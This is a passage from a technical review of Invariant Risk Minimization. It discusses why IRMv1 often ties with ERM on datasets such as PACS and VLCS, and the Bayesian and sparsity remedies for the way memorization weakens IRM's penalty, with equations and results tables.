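PACS and Colored MNIST test different abilities. Colored MNIST has a *correlation shift*, in which the relation between a spurious feature and the label changes. For example, red may indicate one class in training and the other in testing. PACS has a *diversity shift*, in which the environments differ in which spurious features appear and how often. A network trained on photos, cartoons and sketches may have to recognize a dog in a painting. The painting's style is new to the network, so it has not learned to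 associate that style with the wrong class.

An invariance penalty has no obvious advantage in the second case. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment probably reveals nothing about the true relation between image and label. They suspected that ERM did well because of the larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recolored copies of the images). If recoloring happens to cancel a shortcut, it does so for ERM too.

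*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) provides more direct evidence. On Colored MNIST, models with higher accuracy in the training environments had lower accuracy in the test environment. On PACS, VLCS and Rotated MNIST (whose environments are rotation angles), the two accuracies rose together for every method. ERM optimizes performance in the training environments, so on these datasets its objective already favors models that do better in the test environment.

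This explanation for a tie does not depend on training loss, so it would apply however much of its training data a network had memorized.

### Equal accuracy with different calibration

Two methods can tie in accuracy and still have learned different things. Yoshida and Naganuma looked for such differences in *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

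Calibration is related to IRM's condition that examples with the same features should have the same average label in every environment. A model that is equally overconfident in every environment can meet this condition without being calibrated. Yoshida and Naganuma therefore measured how much the expected calibration error (ECE) varies between environments. Equal ECEs are only approximate evidence of invariance, because different patterns of errors can average to the same ECE.

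Across Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS, ERM averaged 77.4% test accuracy and IRMv1 78.1%. These averages are close partly because Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training when a model reached a threshold of validation accuracy, and chose the threshold to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible. They wanted to compare calibration at equal accuracy, so the averages are weak evidence that the methods would have tied without this matching.

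ERM and IRMv1 differ more in calibration. The variance of the ECE across environments, where a lower value means more consistent calibration, averaged 13.35 for ERM and 31.07 for IRMv1. Most of the difference comes from VLCS, where the variance was 17.97 for ERM and 65.99 for IRMv1. If IRMv1 had turned into ERM, the two should have been similarly calibrated. The penalty apparently did affect training on VLCS, but without making the model more invariant.

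IB-IRM, a variant that adds a penalty on the variance of the features, had an average of 9.36. Yoshida and Naganuma describe it as the most consistent method, although IRM Game, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them, had a slightly lower average of 9.22. IB-IRM was also better calibrated than ERM in the test environments, with an average ECE of 7.45 against 10.20. Its variance penalty need not vanish when the training loss does, so the result fits the idea that such a term helps where IRMv1's penalty is weak. But it does not show that memorization had weakened IRMv1's penalty, especially since training stopped early.

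### Language models and weaker shortcuts

Text experiments make it easier to vary the shortcut. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

They began with a toy version. Each "sentence" was the letter a or b, and the first entailed the second if the two letters were equal. They flipped 25% of the training labels and then appended a c or d that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. This task has only eight possible inputs, and each can occur with either label, so no network can memorize the data. ERM reached 85.3% in training and 0% at test, where the added letter always disagreed with the label. IRMv1 worked as intended, reaching 75.4% in training and 100% at test.

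They then added a marker to the second sentence in SNLI, a collection of over half a million real sentence pairs, and trained BERT, a pretrained language model. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. On test data where the marker never matched the label, ERM scored 79.2% and IRMv1 83.5%, while a BERT model trained without markers scored 88.9%. IRMv1 thus recovered about 44% of the accuracy that ERM lost because of the marker.

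Dranker and colleagues explain this small lead by the weakness of the shortcut. The marker alone predicts the training label about 80% of the time, while the sentences themselves allow about 90% accuracy. On Colored MNIST, the shortcut is more predictive than the invariant features. A model gains less from relying on a shortcut when the invariant features are more predictive, and ERM's 79.2% accuracy on examples with misleading markers confirms that it mostly did not rely on them.

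Memorization probably played a minor part in this experiment. Dranker and colleagues kept most of the settings that BERT's developers recommend, which call for only a few passes over the data. They found that IRMv1 became less stable and ERM performed better when the shortcut was weak, few examples contained it, or data were scarce. Memorization could explain the effect of scarce data, but so could chance differences between small samples, which weakened the penalty even in a linear model with four features.

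IRM's performance can also fall dramatically when the spurious feature and the label are strongly correlated, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*. When the correlation is almost perfect, there are few examples in which the spurious feature fails to predict the label.

IRMv1 beat ERM by a wide margin with a pretrained language model in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments from late 2026, where memorization was impossible. But the shortcuts in those experiments also reversed at test time, so the setting differs from PACS and VLCS in at least two ways.

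### Environments that are too similar

IRM learns about a shortcut only from differences between environments. Yoshida and Slavakis argue that small differences and overparameterization reinforce each other, because a model that uses spurious features to reach a low training loss also has a small penalty. In their experiments with a linear model that could not memorize its data, IRMv1 still failed when the environments were similar, so small differences can cause failure without memorization.

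Adding environments did not help unless it also increased the differences between them. Each environment has a number that sets the scale of some of its noise. With three environments at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, IRMv1's mean squared error in the weights on the causes was 0.68. The error was 0.99 with four environments spread over the same range, and 1.18 with five between 0.1 and 0.5, which is worse than ignoring the causes. These averages come from three runs each and vary considerably, but there is no sign in them that more environments were enough.

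The environments in PACS look very different from each other, so they can be "too similar" only in the sense that the relation between shortcuts and labels hardly changes between them. Yoshida and Slavakis's modified penalties simulate more extreme environments by giving some of the existing ones negative weight, which tests whether the environments differ too little. On PACS the two versions scored 75.9% and 72.7%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary IRMv1 and 76.7% for ERM. On VLCS they scored 58.4% and 59.0%, compared with 58.4% for IRMv1. Exaggerating the existing differences therefore did little to raise the scores. This does not rule out memorization, because the modified penalties also depend on the gradient for each training example and vanish when the model fits every example with high confidence.

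IRMv1's linear form can also do worse than ERM on simple problems, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows, even with unlimited data.

### Penalty weight and model selection

A penalty with too small a weight has the same effect as one that has vanished. Yoshida and Slavakis set the weight to 1,000,000 on the colored datasets but to 1 on PACS and VLCS. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses the digit's shape has a lower total loss than one that uses color only when the weight exceeds about 19, so IRMv1 with a weight of 1 would tie with ERM even without memorization. The small weight may partly explain the ties on PACS and VLCS.

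DomainBed covers a much wider range of penalty weights. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew the weight at random between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. They also varied how many steps passed before the full penalty took effect, from 1 to 10,000. If a run lasted 2,500 steps, about 15% of the draws would have ended training before the full penalty took effect. Most runs would still have trained with the full penalty for some time, so the schedule alone is unlikely to explain the result.

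The rule for choosing a run matters more on Colored MNIST. In the standard version, a model that classifies by color is more accurate on new images from the training environments than one that classifies by digit, so choosing runs by that accuracy discards the digit-based model, even if IRM has found one. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose runs with data from the test environment instead, IRM's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2%, while ERM reached only 58.5%. The penalty had therefore worked in some of the runs that were discarded when they chose with data from the training environments.

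Model selection does not explain the ties on photographs and drawings, because IRM had no advantage there even when the best of 20 runs was chosen with data from the test environment, which a real user would not have. IRM scored 84.6% on PACS and ERM 87.1%, and IRM also trailed slightly on VLCS and Terra Incognita. Averaged over all the datasets except Colored MNIST, IRM scored 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

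The choice of test environment can also change which method does better. On Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that IRM Game beat IRMv1 in the usual test environment, where color agrees with the label 10% of the time, but IRMv1 did better in environments where color agrees more than 60% of the time. Averaged over 19 environments, IRMv1 scored 67.1% and IRM Game 65.5%.

### Noise from small batches

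Networks usually learn from small random batches, and a batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient in IRMv1's penalty. Squaring a rough estimate makes it too large on average. If $g$ is the true gradient for an environment, $\hat g$ its estimate from $n$ random examples and $v$ the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \frac{v}{n}.$$

On Colored MNIST, $v$ is about 0.23 for the digit reader and averages about 0.38 for the color reader. With 32 examples per environment, the noise adds 0.007 to the digit reader's penalty and 0.012 to the color reader's. The color reader's true penalty is 0.0075 per environment. With 512 examples, the noise adds only 0.0004 and 0.0007, respectively. The noise can therefore be as large as the true penalty in small batches, but it does not favor the color reader over the digit reader.

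The extra term favors a network that has memorized the data with high confidence, because the gradient is close to zero for each training example, and so $v$ is too. Small batches could therefore encourage memorization. Multiplying the gradients from two independent batches, instead of squaring the gradient from one, removes the extra term on average, though the estimate still fluctuates.

The available experiment shows a benefit from smaller batches. Earlier studies had computed each update on Colored MNIST from all 50,000 images. Zhang and colleagues compared this with batches of about 1,000 and measured average accuracy over the 19 test environments:

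| Method | All images in one batch | Small batches |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13 | 68.33 |
| REx | 67.42 | 68.42 |
| Average of seven methods | 67.02 | 68.44 |

All seven methods improved with small batches, and IRMv1's gap between its best and worst test environments narrowed from 3.4 to 2.0 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to randomness, which helps training escape poor solutions. The number of updates also differed, since 500 passes in single large batches give 500 updates, while 200 passes in small batches give thousands. More updates would normally allow more memorization, but the methods still did better.

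These results are evidence against batch noise as a general cause of ties. Batch noise could still cause ties on DomainBed, whose default batches for photographs contain 32 images per environment, far fewer than 1,000.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The studies that compare Colored MNIST with PACS change the images, the kind of shift and often the penalty weight or the selection rule. To isolate memorization, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the environments fixed. Lin and colleagues' 2021 switch from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 and Zhou and colleagues' experiments with networks of different widths come close to this. But a deeper or wider network may also learn different features, so the experimenter would need to measure the training loss in each environment instead of inferring memorization from size.

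PACS would be a good test case. One could add a colored border to each image and keep a second version of the dataset without borders. The border's color would agree with the label at different rates across the training environments, and the correlation would reverse at test. On each version, the experimenter would train the same network with ERM and IRMv1, using the same batches and a fixed range of penalty weights. They would save every model at several levels of training loss and repeat the runs with stronger and weaker limits on memorization, such as weight decay. For each saved model, they would compute the penalty on both the training images and new images from the same environments.

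If memorization explains the ties, IRMv1 should lead ERM on the bordered images while the training loss is well above zero, and the lead should be smaller in runs that memorize more. In those runs, the penalty should be near zero on the training images but positive on new ones. If the ties on ordinary PACS come from the kind of shift, IRMv1 should not lead ERM on the unbordered images even when the network has memorized almost nothing. A lead that appears only at heavier penalty weights, or only when the experimenter selects models on test data, would point to tuning instead. Repeating the runs with larger batches would show whether noise in the penalty contributes.

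## The Bayesian remedy: penalizing a distribution over classifiers

Lin and colleagues proved that the usual penalties vanish when a model fits its training data perfectly. In the same paper, they proposed Bayesian IRM, which measures invariance with a probability distribution over classifiers instead of a single best classifier. It greatly reduced memorization in their experiments, but other researchers have found much smaller gains. The theory behind the method also does not cover the case it was designed for.

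### A posterior for each environment

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior* $p_0(w)$, a distribution that states how plausible each classifier $w$ is before any data arrive. The data $D$ turn it into a *posterior*:

$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid w)\, p_0(w).$$

The factor $p(D \mid w)$ is the likelihood, the probability that classifier $w$ gives to the observed labels. A classifier has a high posterior probability if it was plausible to begin with and explains the labels well. The posterior is wide when there are few examples, because many classifiers explain them about equally well, and it narrows as examples accumulate.

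The earlier example with two environments of two examples each shows why the posterior's width matters. The true relation was $y = x + \text{noise}$, and the best slopes were 0.9 in one environment and 1.18 in the other. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the prior is nearly flat, the posterior for the slope has a standard deviation of 0.22 in both environments. The two posteriors overlap heavily, so there is little reason to think that the relation differs. IRMv1 uses only the point estimates, and at a weight of 10,000 it gave this invariant feature a penalty of about 9,800.

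For a given representation $\Phi$, Bayesian IRM computes a posterior over classifiers from each environment's data and another from the pooled data. These posteriors should be similar if the features have the same relation to the label in every environment. If $\Phi$ keeps only color, the environments' posteriors should put most of their weight on classifiers that predict the label from color with different levels of confidence.

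### The objective

Let $q(w)$ be the shared posterior and $q^e(w)$ the posterior for environment $e$. The training data from that environment are $D^e$. Lin and colleagues choose the representation by

$$\max_\Phi \sum_e \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\big] + \lambda \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q^e}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\big] \Big) \Big\}.$$

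The first term is the expected log likelihood of the labels when the classifier is drawn from the shared posterior, so it rewards a good fit. The term in parentheses is negative when classifiers drawn from the environment's own posterior fit its data better than those drawn from the shared posterior. Since the loss is the negative log likelihood, this term is InvRat's penalty with each loss averaged over a distribution of classifiers.

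In the four-example case, the shared posterior has a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Compared with the best slope for an environment, it raises that environment's expected loss by about 0.45. The environment's own posterior has a better mean but is wider, and raises the expected loss by 0.50. The penalty on the invariant feature is therefore about $-0.05$ per environment. With point estimates it would be 0.20.

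The penalty in this case is exactly zero when averaged over many possible data sets, while with point estimates it averages 0.25. On average, exact posteriors thus cancel the penalty that an invariant feature receives by chance. In a single data set, the penalty can still be positive or negative, and a large $\lambda$ magnifies the deviation.

### Computing the posteriors

Exact posteriors are usually too expensive to compute for a neural network's classifier. Lin and colleagues use *variational inference*, which looks for the best approximation within a simple family of distributions. For environment $e$ they solve

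$$q^e = \arg\max_{q'} \; \mathbb{E}_{q'}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, p_0),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far $q'$ has moved from the prior. The shared posterior solves the same kind of problem on the data from all environments. The family consists of normal distributions that treat the classifier's weights as independent, and the prior is a normal distribution with mean zero.

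Training estimates the expectations from random draws. If the shared and environment-specific classifiers come from independent draws, the estimated penalty fluctuates even when the two posteriors are identical. By Lin and colleagues' Proposition 3, the variance of an estimate from $K$ draws approaches $c/K$ for some constant $c$ as the data grow, rather than zero. These fluctuations could swamp the penalty late in training, when its true value is small. The remedy is to use the same standard normal noise $\epsilon$ for both classifiers:

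$$w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad w^e = \mu^e + \sigma^e\epsilon.$$

When the posteriors are close, the two classifiers are close on every draw, so the noise cancels in the subtraction. According to Proposition 4, the variance now goes to zero.

Fitting a separate posterior for every environment at every training step would also be slow. Lin and colleagues therefore start from the shared posterior, keep its variance and move its mean by one gradient step on the environment's expected loss:

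$$\mu^e = \mu - \eta\,\nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[\hat R^e(w \circ \Phi)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. (Their printed formula subtracts the gradient of the log likelihood, which would make the fit worse. The sign is right for the loss.) They borrowed the idea from MAML, a method that trains models to adapt to a new task in a few steps.

The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Sample a batch from each environment and compute its features.
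2. Update the shared posterior on the combined batches.
3. Take one gradient step per environment to get the environment-specific posteriors.
4. Draw classifiers from all the posteriors with shared noise and compute the objective.
5. Update the representation.

In a simpler implementation, the classifier is a single random number that multiplies the network's output. Lin and colleagues fix its mean at 1 and tune its variance as a hyperparameter.

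### The connection to IRMv1

If the variance is zero, every posterior is a single classifier, and each environment's classifier is one small gradient step from the shared classifier $\mu$. This step lowers the environment's loss by about $\eta$ times the squared gradient, so with $\mu$ fixed at 1, the penalty is the IRMv1 penalty with weight $\lambda\eta$. If each environment uses its best classifier instead of the one-step classifier, the penalty is the InvRat penalty.

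With a positive variance, the same argument leads to the squared gradient of the *expected* loss over random classifiers. The simplified method is thus IRMv1 applied to a smoothed loss, and it keeps only the smoothing from the Bayesian treatment.

### What a random classifier does to a memorizer

IRMv1's penalty vanishes on memorized data because the loss does. As an illustration of how smoothing can prevent this, let the classifier $w$ be normal with mean 1 and variance 1. It is negative 16% of the time, and a negative $w$ reverses every prediction. For an example that the network classifies correctly with margin $m$, the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-wm})$ is always at least $-wm$, so

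$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1 + e^{-wm})\big] \;\ge\; m\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, -w)\big] \;\approx\; 0.083\,m.$$

Larger margins no longer drive the loss to zero. The following values are for a network that fits every training example with the same margin:

| Margin | Loss, fixed classifier | Expected loss, random classifier | Squared gradient, fixed | Squared gradient, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.36 | 0.057 | 0.20 |
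| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.50 | 0.0011 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.87 | 0.0000002 | 2.6 |

The expected loss is lowest at a margin of about 2. The squared gradient grows with the margin instead of vanishing, because

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{-wm})\big] = -m\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{wm}}\right],$$

and the expectation on the right never falls below 0.16. A correct prediction always pulls the mean upward, and only mistakes can balance it. If a network is equally confident about every image, its gradient can be zero only when it gets more than 16% of an environment's images wrong or its output is zero. A digit reader on Colored MNIST, wrong on 25%, can meet this condition. The partial memorizer described earlier, which was right on 90% of the images in both environments and had no IRMv1 penalty, cannot.

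But the penalty in the table depends only on the margin, so it is the same for a network that follows color and memorizes the exceptions as for one that follows the digit and memorizes the flipped labels. Random classifiers therefore penalize perfect fits without favoring one over another. This keeps the network in the range where the two environments still have different losses and the penalty can detect color.

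The noise can be too large or too small. With variance 1, the digit reader has zero penalty when its expected loss is about 0.76 per environment. A network that always outputs zero also has no penalty and a loss of only 0.69, so this much noise would favor learning nothing. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the classifier is negative about three times in ten million. A memorizer with a margin of 15 then has a loss plus weighted penalty below 0.002 per environment, even at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. The digit reader's total is about 0.57, so this little noise leaves the original problem almost intact.

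This protection comes from holding the variance fixed. A true posterior depends on the data, and thousands of correctly classified examples would practically rule out a negative $w$. The posterior would then narrow around classifiers that preserve the memorized answers, and larger margins could again bring the expected loss close to zero. The method also uses a distribution only for the classifier. The representation is still a point estimate, and most of a deep network's memorization can happen there. The simplified method is arguably closer to training with noise than to Bayesian inference.

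### What the propositions guarantee

Lin and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that if the representation extracts no spurious features, each environment's posterior converges to the shared one as the amount of data grows, and the penalty goes to zero. Lin and colleagues expect a model with spurious features to receive a penalty because the posteriors would differ, but the proposition does not show this.

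Unlimited data is also the wrong setting for testing a remedy for memorization, because with enough Colored MNIST images, no network of fixed size could memorize the flipped labels, and IRMv1 would already penalize a network that predicts from color. Bayesian IRM is meant to correct a failure that occurs on finite samples, where Proposition 2 gives no guarantee.

The proof uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which a posterior approaches a narrow normal distribution around the best classifier as the sample grows. To conclude that all the posteriors approach the same distribution, Lin and colleagues assume that invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, which is stronger than assuming only that their relation to the label is the same. The cause $X_1$ in the original IRM paper's numerical example violates the stronger assumption because its variance differs between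 environments.

The extra assumption matters little if some available classifier matches the true relation exactly, which the proof also assumes. Different feature distributions then give the posteriors different widths, but both still narrow around the same classifier. If no classifier fits exactly, they can narrow around different ones. Suppose the average label is $x^2$ in both environments, with $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first and from 1 to 2 in the second. The best straight line has a slope of 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second. More data would make a linear model's two posteriors more clearly different, and the method would penalize an invariant feature.

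### Results on small samples

The original experiments are much more favorable than the theory. On Colored MNIST, with 390 units per hidden layer, Lin and colleagues obtained these test accuracies in percent:

| Training images | Bayesian IRM | Points below the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 69.97 | 2.5 |
| 40,000 | 69.47 | 2.1 |
| 30,000 | 69.06 | 1.1 |
| 20,000 | 67.02 | 2.4 |
| 15,000 | 66.78 | 1.3 |
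| 10,000 | 66.40 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 60.01 | 4.1 |

Bayesian IRM lost about 10 points of accuracy when the number of images fell from 50,000 to 5,000, while IRMv1 lost 41. Its accuracy also dropped less than that of REx as networks became wider. With 10,000 images, increasing the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units reduced Bayesian IRM's accuracy from 67.4% to 63.5% and REx's from 55.2% to 32.4%.

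With 10,000 images, the network scored 66.67% on its training data and 66.40% at test, so it had memorized almost nothing, as expected if random classifiers work by discouraging memorization. As further evidence, the non-invariant indicator, the share of predictions that change with color, fell toward zero together with the penalty. Limiting memorization does not seem to be the whole explanation, since IRMv1 with stronger weight decay and early stopping also had low training accuracy but reached only 50.69% at test.

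Bayesian IRM was also tested with ResNet-18 on two other datasets. ColoredObject places eight kinds of objects, cut out of photographs, on colored backgrounds, and CifarMnist joins a small photograph to a digit. In both, 10% of the labels are noisy, and the shortcut agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test. On ColoredObject, Bayesian IRM scored 78.1% against the oracle's 85.3%, recovering about 80% of the accuracy that ERM lost to the shortcut. On CifarMnist, it scored 59.3% against the oracle's 83.7%, recovering only about 45% of the lost accuracy.

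The CifarMnist result beats the other methods in the same paper by 7 points, but those methods may be capable of higher scores. In the 2021 study by Lin, Lian and Zhang, a version of InvRat reached 77.6% with ResNet-18 on a similar combination of photographs and digits. The shortcut rates and training schedule differed, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

An ablation with 20,000 Colored MNIST images separates the parts of the method:

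| Version | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 67.02 |
| Environment posteriors without the one-step estimate | 67.32 |
| Independent noise instead of shared noise | 63.86 |
| Point estimates instead of distributions | 57.26 |

Using distributions instead of point estimates accounts for most of the gain. With point estimates, the score is almost identical to InvRat's 57.25% on the same amount of data, as expected, because the two penalties are then the same. The one-step estimate reduces accuracy very little. The ablation does not vary the width of the distributions or compare fixed with learned variances, so it cannot show whether the benefit comes from Bayesian inference or from added noise.

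The linear regression with four features suggests a benefit that has nothing to do with memorization. With 500 examples, Bayesian IRM had a mean squared error of 3.86 at test, compared with 13.75 for IRMv1, and with 5,000 examples the errors were 1.82 and 2.15. Noise in a single multiplier would not change the penalty here. For squared error and a multiplier with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

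$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - wf)^2\big] = (y - \mu f)^2 + \sigma^2 f^2,$$

where $f$ is the network's output, and the gradient with respect to $\mu$ does not depend on $\sigma$. The extra term $\sigma^2 f^2$ only discourages large outputs. If Lin and colleagues fitted the posteriors in full, a better explanation is that wide posteriors cancel the chance penalties on the invariant features, as in the four-example case.

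The method adds a modest amount of computation. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the small network on Colored MNIST and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18. The ratio is lower for the larger network because only the classifier has a posterior. Prediction takes no extra computation because the trained network does not need random draws.

### Tests by other researchers

In three later comparisons, Bayesian IRM usually did slightly better than IRMv1 on data with artificial shortcuts, but it had no consistent advantage over ERM on more realistic images.

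Zhang and colleagues reported these average accuracies and gaps between the best and worst test environment, in percent:

| Dataset | ERM, average | IRMv1, average | Bayesian IRM, average | IRMv1, gap | Bayesian IRM, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.2 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Colored-Object | 41.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
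| CelebA | 72.4 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 15.0 | 15.8 |

The Bayesian method beats IRMv1 by 0.4 to 1.5 points in average accuracy. On Colored MNIST, the lead was 0.8 points when each update used all the images, and half that with small batches. On Colored-Object, the lead was 0.7 points, compared with 6.7 in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues generated the shortcut in the same way as the original paper, but the original score came from one test environment and a different training schedule.

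The strongest claim for Bayesian IRM concerns scarce data, and these results do not contradict it because Zhang and colleagues used the full 50,000 Colored MNIST images. At that size, the original lead was also only 2.5 points. Their test of network width is more relevant to overparameterization. Most methods lost accuracy above 390 units per hidden layer, and beyond about 800 units Bayesian IRM was among the three methods that best combined accuracy and stability.

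The method still depends on differences between the environments. When Zhang and colleagues trained on two environments where color agreed with the label 90% and 85% of the time, IRMv1 and Bayesian IRM both scored 67.4%. With a third environment at 80%, Bayesian IRM scored 0.9 points higher than IRMv1.

Yoshida and Slavakis found a similar pattern with ResNet-18. Bayesian IRM scored 66.5% on Colored MNIST and 75.5% on colored FashionMNIST, 1.8 and 1.2 points above IRMv1. On PACS it scored 76.3%, slightly below ERM's 76.7%, and on VLCS it scored 56.7%, below both ERM and IRMv1. They also combined Bayesian IRM with one of their own modifications, which penalizes differences between the environments' gradient penalties. This raised Colored MNIST accuracy to 69.0% but changed the PACS and VLCS scores by no more than 0.2 points.

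Yoshida and Naganuma report the least favorable results for Bayesian IRM. Averaged over Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS, it scored 75.0% and ERM scored 77.4%. Most of the difference came from PACS, where Bayesian IRM scored 67.2% and ERM 73.8%. Bayesian IRM's calibration error also varied more between environments, with an average variance of 20.16 against ERM's 13.35.

This is a weak test of the idea. Yoshida and Naganuma computed the IRMv1 loss as an average over five random classifiers, and they tried noise with standard deviations of only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, the noise would hardly affect a memorizer with large margins. They also used early stopping to equalize test accuracies. However, an effect that appears only at the right noise level is harder to use, because the user must find that level without data from the test environment.

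### Other Bayesian methods

*A Bit More Bayesian* (Xiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) combined distributions over weights with invariance before Bayesian IRM did, using variational inference for both the representation and the classifier. The method draws examples with the same label from different environments and matches the network's outputs on them. Lin and colleagues point out that label noise undermines this, because two examples with the same recorded label may belong to different classes. In their Colored MNIST experiments, the method scored between 43% and 52% at every sample size.

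Later work applies similar tools to other problems. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) uses variational inference to extend IRM to environments that arrive one after another. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses IRM to learn text representations of image categories and adds normal distributions over the parameters to reduce overfitting to the categories seen in training.

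A different approach computes a posterior over which features are invariant. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) assigns a probability to each candidate set of features. For each set, it compares the likelihood of the labels under a model estimated from one environment with their likelihood under a model estimated from the pooled data. A ratio of one indicates invariance. An older method, invariant causal prediction, tests each set separately and keeps only the features common to all the sets that pass, which often leaves none. The posterior recovers more of the invariant features because it does not discard a feature whenever one accepted set lacks it.

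Memorization could make this comparison uninformative too. The method estimates both models by maximum likelihood, and if they are flexible enough to fit every label, both assign the observed labels a probability of one. The ratio is then one for any set of features that permits such a fit, even a spurious set. A distribution over feature sets therefore helps only if the models that score the sets cannot memorize the labels.

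*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) offers stronger guarantees for a more restricted problem. Its prior gives each variable some probability of having no effect. If the effects are large enough to detect and certain other conditions hold, the posterior concentrates on the true set of invariant variables as the data grow, even if the model of the spurious variables is wrong. The estimated effects become more precise as the total number of examples across all environments increases. But these theorems concern the coefficients of variables that are known in advance, whereas a deep network has to learn its features from the same data it can memorize.

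## The sparsity remedy: limiting which weights or features are used

Sparsity methods limit how many weights or features a network can use, so that it may be unable to fit every label. Bayesian IRM, by contrast, leaves the network able to memorize but penalizes a perfect fit. The main sparsity method, Sparse IRM, almost matches the oracle on Colored MNIST, but its theory describes a far smaller model than the networks in the experiments.

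### What a budget can do

A linear model memorizes noise by combining many features, since no single random feature fits the noise well. With $n$ examples and $d$ random features, the best single feature explains about $2\ln d/n$ of the variance of the label noise. For 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, that is less than 2%. The best ten together explain less than a fifth, while a thousand together explain all of it. If the model can use only ten features, its training losses stay well above zero, so an invariance penalty can again compare them across environments.

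Zhou and colleagues, who introduced Sparse IRM, argue that a small network lacks the capacity for all the spurious and random features, so it must use the invariant ones to lower its loss. But color is a single, highly predictive feature, and a network large enough to learn digits can also learn color, so the penalty is still needed to exclude it. On Colored MNIST with 50,000 images and 640 units per hidden layer, sparsity without a penalty raised ERM's test accuracy only from 22.57% to 23.51%.

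### Pruning after training

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, looked for a smaller network inside a trained one. Their method, MRM, builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can perform as well when trained alone.

Zhou and colleagues object that pruning may come too late. In their linear model, a classifier with enough spurious and random features can fit the data perfectly while giving the invariant features no weight. A rule that removes small weights then permanently deletes the invariant features.

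This is a worst case, because the result shows only that such a classifier exists. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest norm that fit the data, and these usually give every feature some weight. But an invariant feature whose values are small gets a small weight, so pruning could still remove it.

The experiments suggest that MRM can fail either by not stopping memorization or by discarding useful features. On Full Colored MNIST with 50,000 images and width 640, the pruned IRMv1 network fitted 90.0% of the training labels, about as many as the unpruned one, and scored 55.9% at test. With the REx penalty, the pruned network fitted only 70.2% of the training labels, compared with 79.7% for the oracle, yet it still scored 14 points below the oracle at test. Memorization doesn't explain that gap well, but the loss of useful features could.

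### How Sparse IRM works

Sparse IRM imposes the limit throughout training. Let $L$ be the usual objective, the training losses plus $\lambda$ times the IRMv1 or REx penalty. A mask $m$ switches each of the representation's $d_\Phi$ weights on or off, and at most $K$ of them can be on:

$$\min_{v,\,\Phi,\,m} L(v,\; m \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m \in \{0,1\}^{d_\Phi}, \quad \sum_i m_i \le K.$$

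Here $v$ is the classifier, and $m \circ \Phi$ multiplies each weight by its mask value.

There are too many masks to try them all, so Zhou and colleagues make the mask random. Weight $i$ is active with probability $s_i$, and training minimizes the expected objective while keeping the expected number of active weights, $\sum_i s_i$, at or below $K$.

The probabilities can change gradually, but an on-or-off draw has no useful gradient. The method therefore replaces the draw with a smooth version, the Gumbel-Softmax:

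$$\tilde m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} + g_1 - g_0}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution. The numerator is positive with probability exactly $s_i$. For a small temperature $\tau$ the result is almost always close to 0 or 1, and a larger $\tau$ makes it smoother.

Training repeats four steps:

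1. Sample a batch from each environment.
2. Draw a soft mask and compute the penalized loss.
3. Take a gradient step on the probabilities and project them back onto the budget.
4. Take a gradient step on the weights.

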